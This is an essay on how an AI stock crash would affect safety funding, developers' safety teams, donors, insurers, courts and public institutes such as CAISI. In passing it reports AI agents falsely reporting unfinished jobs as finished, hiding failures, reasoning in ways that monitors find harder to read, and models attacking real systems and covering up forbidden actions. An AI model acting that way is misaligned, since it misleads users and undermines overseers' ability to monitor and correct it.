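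Anthropic provided a rough test of buyers' priorities in February 2026, when it removed a commitment from its safety framework that could have stopped a release. It replaced the commitment with goals that it publishes and grades itself. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. She has long argued that Anthropic worries too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm chatbots do now.

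Customers don't seem to have minded that Anthropic broke its promise. Rijo reports that by September 30, more than 1,900 of them had each spent over $1 million in twelve months, and existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Spending might have grown even faster if Anthropic had kept the promise, but there is no sign of a boycott. When growth slowed in the summer, Mowshowitz blamed unpopular models, a strong competitor, possible seasonal effects and "data retention issues" with Claude Fable. Retaining data can help safety but hurt sales, because staff need records of conversations to look for misuse, and many businesses would rather have those records deleted.

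In the clearest case of a buyer acting on a developer's safety policy, the buyer wanted fewer restrictions, and the developer put its sales at risk by keeping them. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War later designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in September. According to Nolan, the company warns that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts.

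Cloud companies may have more influence than individual buyers. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If one of them required proof of certain tests before listing a model, the developer would find it hard to refuse. But all three invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power and compete with it, so they have mixed incentives to be strict.

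### What insurers and courts can enforce

Insurers could reward safety work by charging careful developers lower premiums, but they would first have to know how to price the risk. According to Nolan, Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cost more than any one insurer, or perhaps all insurers together, could pay. If insurers won't cover such an incident, developers can't use good evaluations to get cheaper coverage for it.

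Some insurers have tried to avoid AI claims altogether. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude such claims, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Others have sold narrow cover, such as a policy developed by the start-up Armilla and launched at Lloyd's of London in 2025, which pays out when an AI tool performs much worse than expected. An insurer offering that policy has a reason to test a tool's accuracy before agreeing to cover it, but much less reason to check whether the model can explain how to make nerve gas.

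Lawsuits put more direct pressure on developers. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida did in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

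These cases give OpenAI a financial reason to employ people who study how ChatGPT treats vulnerable users, but much less reason to employ biological evaluators. A family can often show a court what a chatbot told their child, because the conversation is on record, while tracing a disease outbreak to a particular model's advice would be much harder. The suits could also backfire if a developer's liability depends partly on having called its product safe, because its lawyers may then advise it to promise less, which would be cheaper than testing more.

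### How a commercial defence changes the work

Safety staff who depend on customers for their budget have to choose problems that customers care about. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year from agents and loses 3% of that because the agents sometimes report unfinished jobs as finished. A $5 million project that halves the loss saves $30 million a year. There is no comparable estimate for a $5 million project on whether future models might hide their goals, so a manager who can fund only one will probably choose the first.

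The first project could still help with the second problem. Researchers who learn why an agent lies about a missing file may find a method that also detects more serious deception. But they may end the work once customers stop complaining. If training has taught the agent to hide its failures better, complaints will fall even though the agent has become harder to trust. Researchers who discover this may also struggle to publish it, since the paper would reflect badly on a product that funds their salaries.

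Safety teams can move towards immediate problems for reasons unrelated to sales. Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Its long-term aim was to explain models fully by breaking them down into understandable parts. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

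The team's reasons were technical. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going better. The need for such translations had also become more urgent. Developers often check a model by reading its written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing its reasoning down than earlier Claude models could. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so investigators needed to know what the models had been "thinking".

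Lindsey does not mention money, and Anthropic was raising record sums at the time. The team also kept some basic research on how models think and how training shapes their behaviour. A year earlier, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems they could try to solve directly, with experiments to measure their progress.

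The new priorities would still be easier to defend in a downturn. Anthropic already uses some of the team's tools in its monitors, although Lindsey cautions that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence. An executive looking for savings can therefore see what would stop working if the team closed. Cutting the remaining long-term research would have no such visible effect, and would become even less noticeable as fewer people work on it.

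### What advertisers did after X's cuts

Trust-and-safety staff once had their own commercial defence, which was that advertisers would leave a platform full of abuse. Many advertisers did leave X, formerly Twitter. Its advertising revenue was about $4.5 billion in 2021, the last full year before Elon Musk bought it, and in July 2023 he said it had fallen by about half. Apple, Disney, IBM and others suspended their advertising that November, after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and the campaign group Media Matters reported that advertisements were appearing beside pro-Nazi content.

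X's cuts to safety staff may well have cost it more than they saved. The company had eliminated about 1,200 trust-and-safety jobs by May 2023. Even at a generous $200,000 each, that would save about $240 million a year, while advertising revenue had fallen by more than $2 billion. If the cuts caused just over a tenth of that fall, X lost more revenue than it saved in pay. Nobody knows how much of the fall they caused, because advertisers were also reacting to Musk's posts and the return of banned users.

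X did not restore the jobs after it lost the revenue, and it went on to cut its moderators by almost another 20%. Musk blamed activists for driving advertisers away, which gave him no reason to rehire moderators. In August 2024 X sued an advertisers' association and several of its members, accusing them of an illegal boycott.

Advertisers' stated intentions were also a poor guide to what happened next. In 2024 the research company Kantar surveyed about 1,000 senior marketers and found that a net 26% planned to spend less on X the following year. Only 4% thought advertising there was safe for their brand. Yet in March 2025 the forecaster Emarketer expected X's advertising revenue to grow by 16.5% that year, to about $2.3 billion. It thought some companies were spending there because they feared legal or political trouble if they stayed away. Surveys in which businesses say they value AI safety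 deserve similar caution.

AI customers have more reason than advertisers to insist on reliability, because an unreliable agent damages their own business, but less reason to insist on the rarer kinds of testing. An advertiser could see its logo next to a racist post, whereas a bank that uses Claude to process loans would never notice that Anthropic had skipped a test for biological weapons risks.

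## What a crash would do to donors, outside evaluators and public institutes

Outside researchers sometimes find out when a developer has skipped a safety test, but customers rarely do. Charities, governments and the developers pay for these researchers' work. If developers cut their safety staff in a downturn, outside organisations could take over part of the job, as long as they still had money. Much of that money comes from people who got rich from AI companies, so a crash could shrink outside organisations' budgets at the same time as developers' safety teams.

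### Who pays for outside safety work

The largest donor by far is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, through their foundation, Good Ventures. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Its plans changed quickly, since in March it still warned in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not increase dramatically this year.

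The *AI safety funder bulletin* estimates what each of the main donors gives to AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (estimate) | Where its money comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mostly Tuna and Moskovitz |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Wealthy donors whom it advises |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | A large stake in OpenAI |
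| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Its own funds, partly invested for profit |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | The investor Jaan Tallinn |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

These figures are rough because the bulletin counts a different set of Coefficient's grants than Coefficient does, and it estimates Longview's 2026 total by doubling what Longview reported for the first half of the year. With five smaller funds included, the 2026 estimates come to about $1.8 billion, more than three times the 2025 total. Coefficient supplies over half of the 2026 amount.

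Coefficient has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, whose chief scientist helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and is roughly tripling its capacity.

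METR investigates developers more directly than most evaluators do. It does not accept payment from them for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. This policy makes its findings more credible but leaves it dependent on donations. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from many philanthropists. Apollo Research also relied on philanthropic grants when it started in 2023.

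Commercial evaluators sell their tests to developers, so they would lose business as soon as their clients cut spending. The EU's requirement for outside evaluation would preserve some demand. But an evaluator with only two or three clients left would find it harder to publish findings that embarrassed one of them.

### Why the money falls with AI shares

Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic, also invested. The people or organisations behind four of the six funders in the table therefore invested in Anthropic in the same round, and a fifth funder owns part of OpenAI. Some of the early investors may have sold shares since then. Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to *Anthropic's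 record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). That deals with one conflict of interest, but the amount available for charity still depends on Anthropic's share price.

Anthropic and its staff have promised far more than all these funders give. The company has put shares into a Public Benefit Fund, employees have pledged some of theirs, and the company matches those pledges with up to three shares for each one given. These three commitments were worth around $156 billion early on the first day of trading, when the share price was about $95, and about $144 billion at the close two trading days later, on November 23 (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). The $12 billion drop is about twelve times what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year. If the share price halved from there, the commitments would be worth about $72 billion. AI safety would get only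 part of that, since many of these donors also care about poverty, health or animal welfare.

The company's seven founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledge was worth nearly $80 billion at the last private price in October (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*) and $112 billion at the IPO price. The founders can revoke it and have not decided who will get the money or when.

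Few of these people can protect their donations by selling now. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait up to a year after the IPO, so the share price next spring will matter more to charities than today's price. But Anthropic let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, and anyone who kept the proceeds in cash would not lose that money in a crash.

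Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, warned AI safety organisations in May 2024 that a crash could reduce their funding. Nvidia's shares had fallen about 60% in 2022. Todd used the price of options on the shares, which reflects how much traders expect them to move, to estimate a 15% chance that they would halve within a year. One reader's method put the chance nearer 5%. Investors might sell merely because AI revenue failed to double one year. Donors' other shares and cryptocurrency would probably fall at the same time. Todd expected safety funding to tighten noticeably in a crash, though by less than it had in 2023.

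Suppose a donor has $2 billion, nearly all of it in AI shares, and gives away 10% of it every year. Of that $200 million, $70 million pays for grants already promised and $130 million is for new ones. If the donor's wealth halves, 10% is only $100 million. The grants already promised still take $70 million, so new grants fall to $30 million, a cut of 77%. A donor who expects dangerous AI within five years might choose to keep giving $200 million a year, even though the remaining $1 billion would run out in that time if it earned nothing.

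As this example shows, the timing of a grant matters a lot. An organisation one month into a three-year grant could mostly ignore the crash, while one whose grant was about to expire would be competing for the $30 million.

Todd also suggested, as a consolation, that a crash might mean there is more time for safety work. Donors who hold AI shares are richest when AI is advancing quickly, which is when safety work is most urgent. Investing with this in mind is called mission hedging. It only works if share prices and AI progress move together, but in the autumn of 2026 Nvidia lost a third of its value while models kept getting better. A crash caused by high interest rates or too much debt could leave safety organisations with less money and no extra time.

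Some of Todd's readers wanted safety donors to sell their AI shares anyway, because a donor whose fortune depends on AI companies might hesitate to fund campaigns to restrain them. Todd took that worry seriously. But if AI came to dominate the stock market, donors who had sold would miss most of the gains when they most needed the money.

Todd's warning needs some updating because AI companies have become so much more valuable. If Anthropic's shares fell by half from their price on November 23, the company would be worth roughly $800 billion, still about twice its valuation in February 2026. Its early investors would be richer than they were at the start of the year. Organisations that had expanded because they expected a large increase in donations would be in the most trouble. Coefficient is encouraging its grantees to make bigger plans, partly to prepare for such an increase, although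 it admits that nobody knows how much money will come.

Donors also have more money waiting than anyone can currently give away well. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring appeal from Coefficient, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance but depend on a tiny number of advisers to find projects. If those advisers can vet $3 billion of projects a year, a fall in the waiting money from $40 billion to $20 billion need not reduce giving for several years. Giving would probably fall anyway, because people who have just lost half their wealth tend to put off large gifts.

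### What happened when FTX collapsed

Safety organisations have suddenly lost a major donor before. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, set up the FTX Future Fund in February 2022 to pay for work on AI safety, pandemics and other long-term dangers. It planned to give at least $100 million that year, and by the autumn it had committed about $160 million. The fund's staff resigned on November 10, warning that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

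Organisations still waiting for promised money did not get it, and FTX's bankruptcy lawyers could try to recover what had already been paid, because much of it had belonged to FTX's customers. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, decided to return its $1.25 million grant. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several related projects, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million.

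Other funders stepped in within weeks, but only to cover emergencies. Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money, but paused most other new funding commitments for work on long-term risks. It lifted the pause in early 2023 and set a stricter standard for grants. It also had less to spend, because Meta's shares had fallen by nearly two-thirds in 2022. In July 2022, it had cut its planned giving to the global health charities recommended by GiveWell from $500 million to $350 million, largely because of the falling market.

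Replacing the growth in funding that FTX had promised took much longer. Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants were still only $46 million in 2024, then more than tripled to $157 million in 2025. After FTX collapsed, a well-known organisation in the middle of a project could therefore hope for a rescue, but someone starting a new organisation might have had to wait two years.

An AI crash would be milder than FTX's collapse in some ways. Charities could keep the donations they had already received, because the money wouldn't have been stolen. AI shares would also probably keep some value, whereas FTX's promises became worthless within days. But FTX was a single donor, while an AI crash would shrink the wealth of several at once, including the ones who helped last time. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal research charity, told Pollard that groups in this movement had learned not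 to rely too heavily on one funder. Having several funders helps much less if they all own AI shares.

A donor with cash to spend could do a lot of good in a slump. In the letter, Coefficient's chief executive complains that Coefficient has to compete for staff with AI companies where safety researchers could earn millions of dollars a year. Much of that pay is in shares, so a crash would make outside jobs more attractive even to people who had not been laid off.

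### Public institutes

Government funding does not depend on Nvidia's share price, so it should be steadier than donations. The US government allocates $10 million a year to its AI testing centre, about an eighth of what Britain spends on the UK AI Security Institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That puts the British budget at around $80 million. Coefficient's single grant to Resolution equals 16 years of the American centre's funding.

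A crash could still shrink these budgets by reducing tax revenue. A steady budget also doesn't guarantee access to models. Anthropic reportedly left the British institute out of the pre-release tests of Claude Mythos 5.1.

The American centre has suffered far more from politics than from a shortage of money. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) under President Trump, and has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the head of the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became acting director. The centre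 still had no permanent director in November.

In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. An Associated Press report on ABC News adds that the White House had informally asked staff to report to one of its offices, and that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

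Congress may give the centre a bigger budget. *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that in June a House committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called that amount "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The bill would only permit the funding, and a separate spending bill would have to provide it. Congress has not yet settled the 2027 spending bill that covers NIST and has until December 11 to do so, according to *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026).

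This turmoil had nothing to do with the market. It happened while AI companies were booming and OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Going another year without a permanent director would probably damage the centre more than a year of falling AI share prices.

### Whether a crash would help or hurt campaigns for AI rules

A crash could also make politicians take AI safety less seriously. Todd expected people who had warned loudly about AI to "look pretty dumb for a while", and thought new policies could become harder to pass for some years. Many of those people have said that extremely powerful AI could arrive within a few years. A voter who sees AI companies going bankrupt might reasonably conclude that the technology was overhyped and that the warnings were part of the hype. Opponents of regulation would encourage that view, and politicians would be dealing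 with layoffs and lost pensions. Todd also worried about a spiral in which funding cuts damage morale, leading to public infighting and then more hostile press coverage.

Remmelt draws nearly the opposite conclusion. AI executives trying to keep their companies alive would have less time to lobby, journalists would criticize companies they used to admire, and the public would be angry about the waste. Artists, privacy campaigners, environmentalists and families harmed by deepfakes already have complaints about AI. Together they could demand product liability, limits on computing power and protection for workers, none of which requires a belief in superintelligence. Remmelt would also rather campaign while the industry is weak than wait for a disaster, because by then AI might be more dangerous and better funded.

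Remmelt also expects people to ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash, and concludes that safety researchers are badly placed to lead the campaign. The two disagree mainly over whether other groups could win binding rules without safety researchers. Even if those groups succeeded, the rules might not protect safety teams. A ban on training models with artists' work, for example, would not pay for biological evaluations.

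Several readers doubted that AI companies would become as weak as Remmelt expects. One argued that larger companies would buy the ones that failed and that people would keep using AI. Another noted that Google has plenty of its own money. Anthropic's record IPO strengthens their case, because lobbying costs very little compared with what the company raised. Campaigners for AI rules also depend partly on money from AI companies. Canelakes reports that Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that advocates AI safeguards. A company in trouble could easily stop such donations.

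There is some historical evidence for both sides. In May 2000, two months after dot-com shares peaked, the US Federal Trade Commission asked Congress to pass an online privacy law. By October 2001 the commission had a new chairman, who thought such a law was premature, and Congress did not pass one in the following years. That fits Todd's prediction, although a new president and the September 11 attacks had also changed the government's priorities.

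The 2008 financial crisis fits Remmelt's view better. Congress passed sweeping new rules for banks in July 2010, less than two years after Lehman Brothers failed. But taxpayers had rescued the banks, and millions of people had lost jobs or homes. If an AI crash mostly hurt shareholders, the pressure for new laws would be weaker.

The cryptocurrency industry may be the closest comparison. After FTX collapsed, American regulators sued several large crypto companies, but Congress didn't pass a major crypto law until July 2025, more than two years later. By then prices had recovered, the industry had spent over $100 million on the 2024 elections, and much of the industry wanted the law that passed.

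Judging by these cases, a bust can lead to strict rules if it hurts people who never invested, and those rules tend to address the cause of that harm. A fall in share prices alone would probably do little for AI safety. Todd's fear also looks somewhat less justified than it did in 2024, when most warnings were about the future. In 2026 AI agents broke into outside companies' systems, and a crash would not make people forget that.

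Campaigners would have to move quickly, though. The bank rules took 22 months to pass, and the crypto industry regained its influence in Washington in about two years. Groups hoping to use an AI crash would need enough money to keep working for that long, just when many of their donors had less to give.
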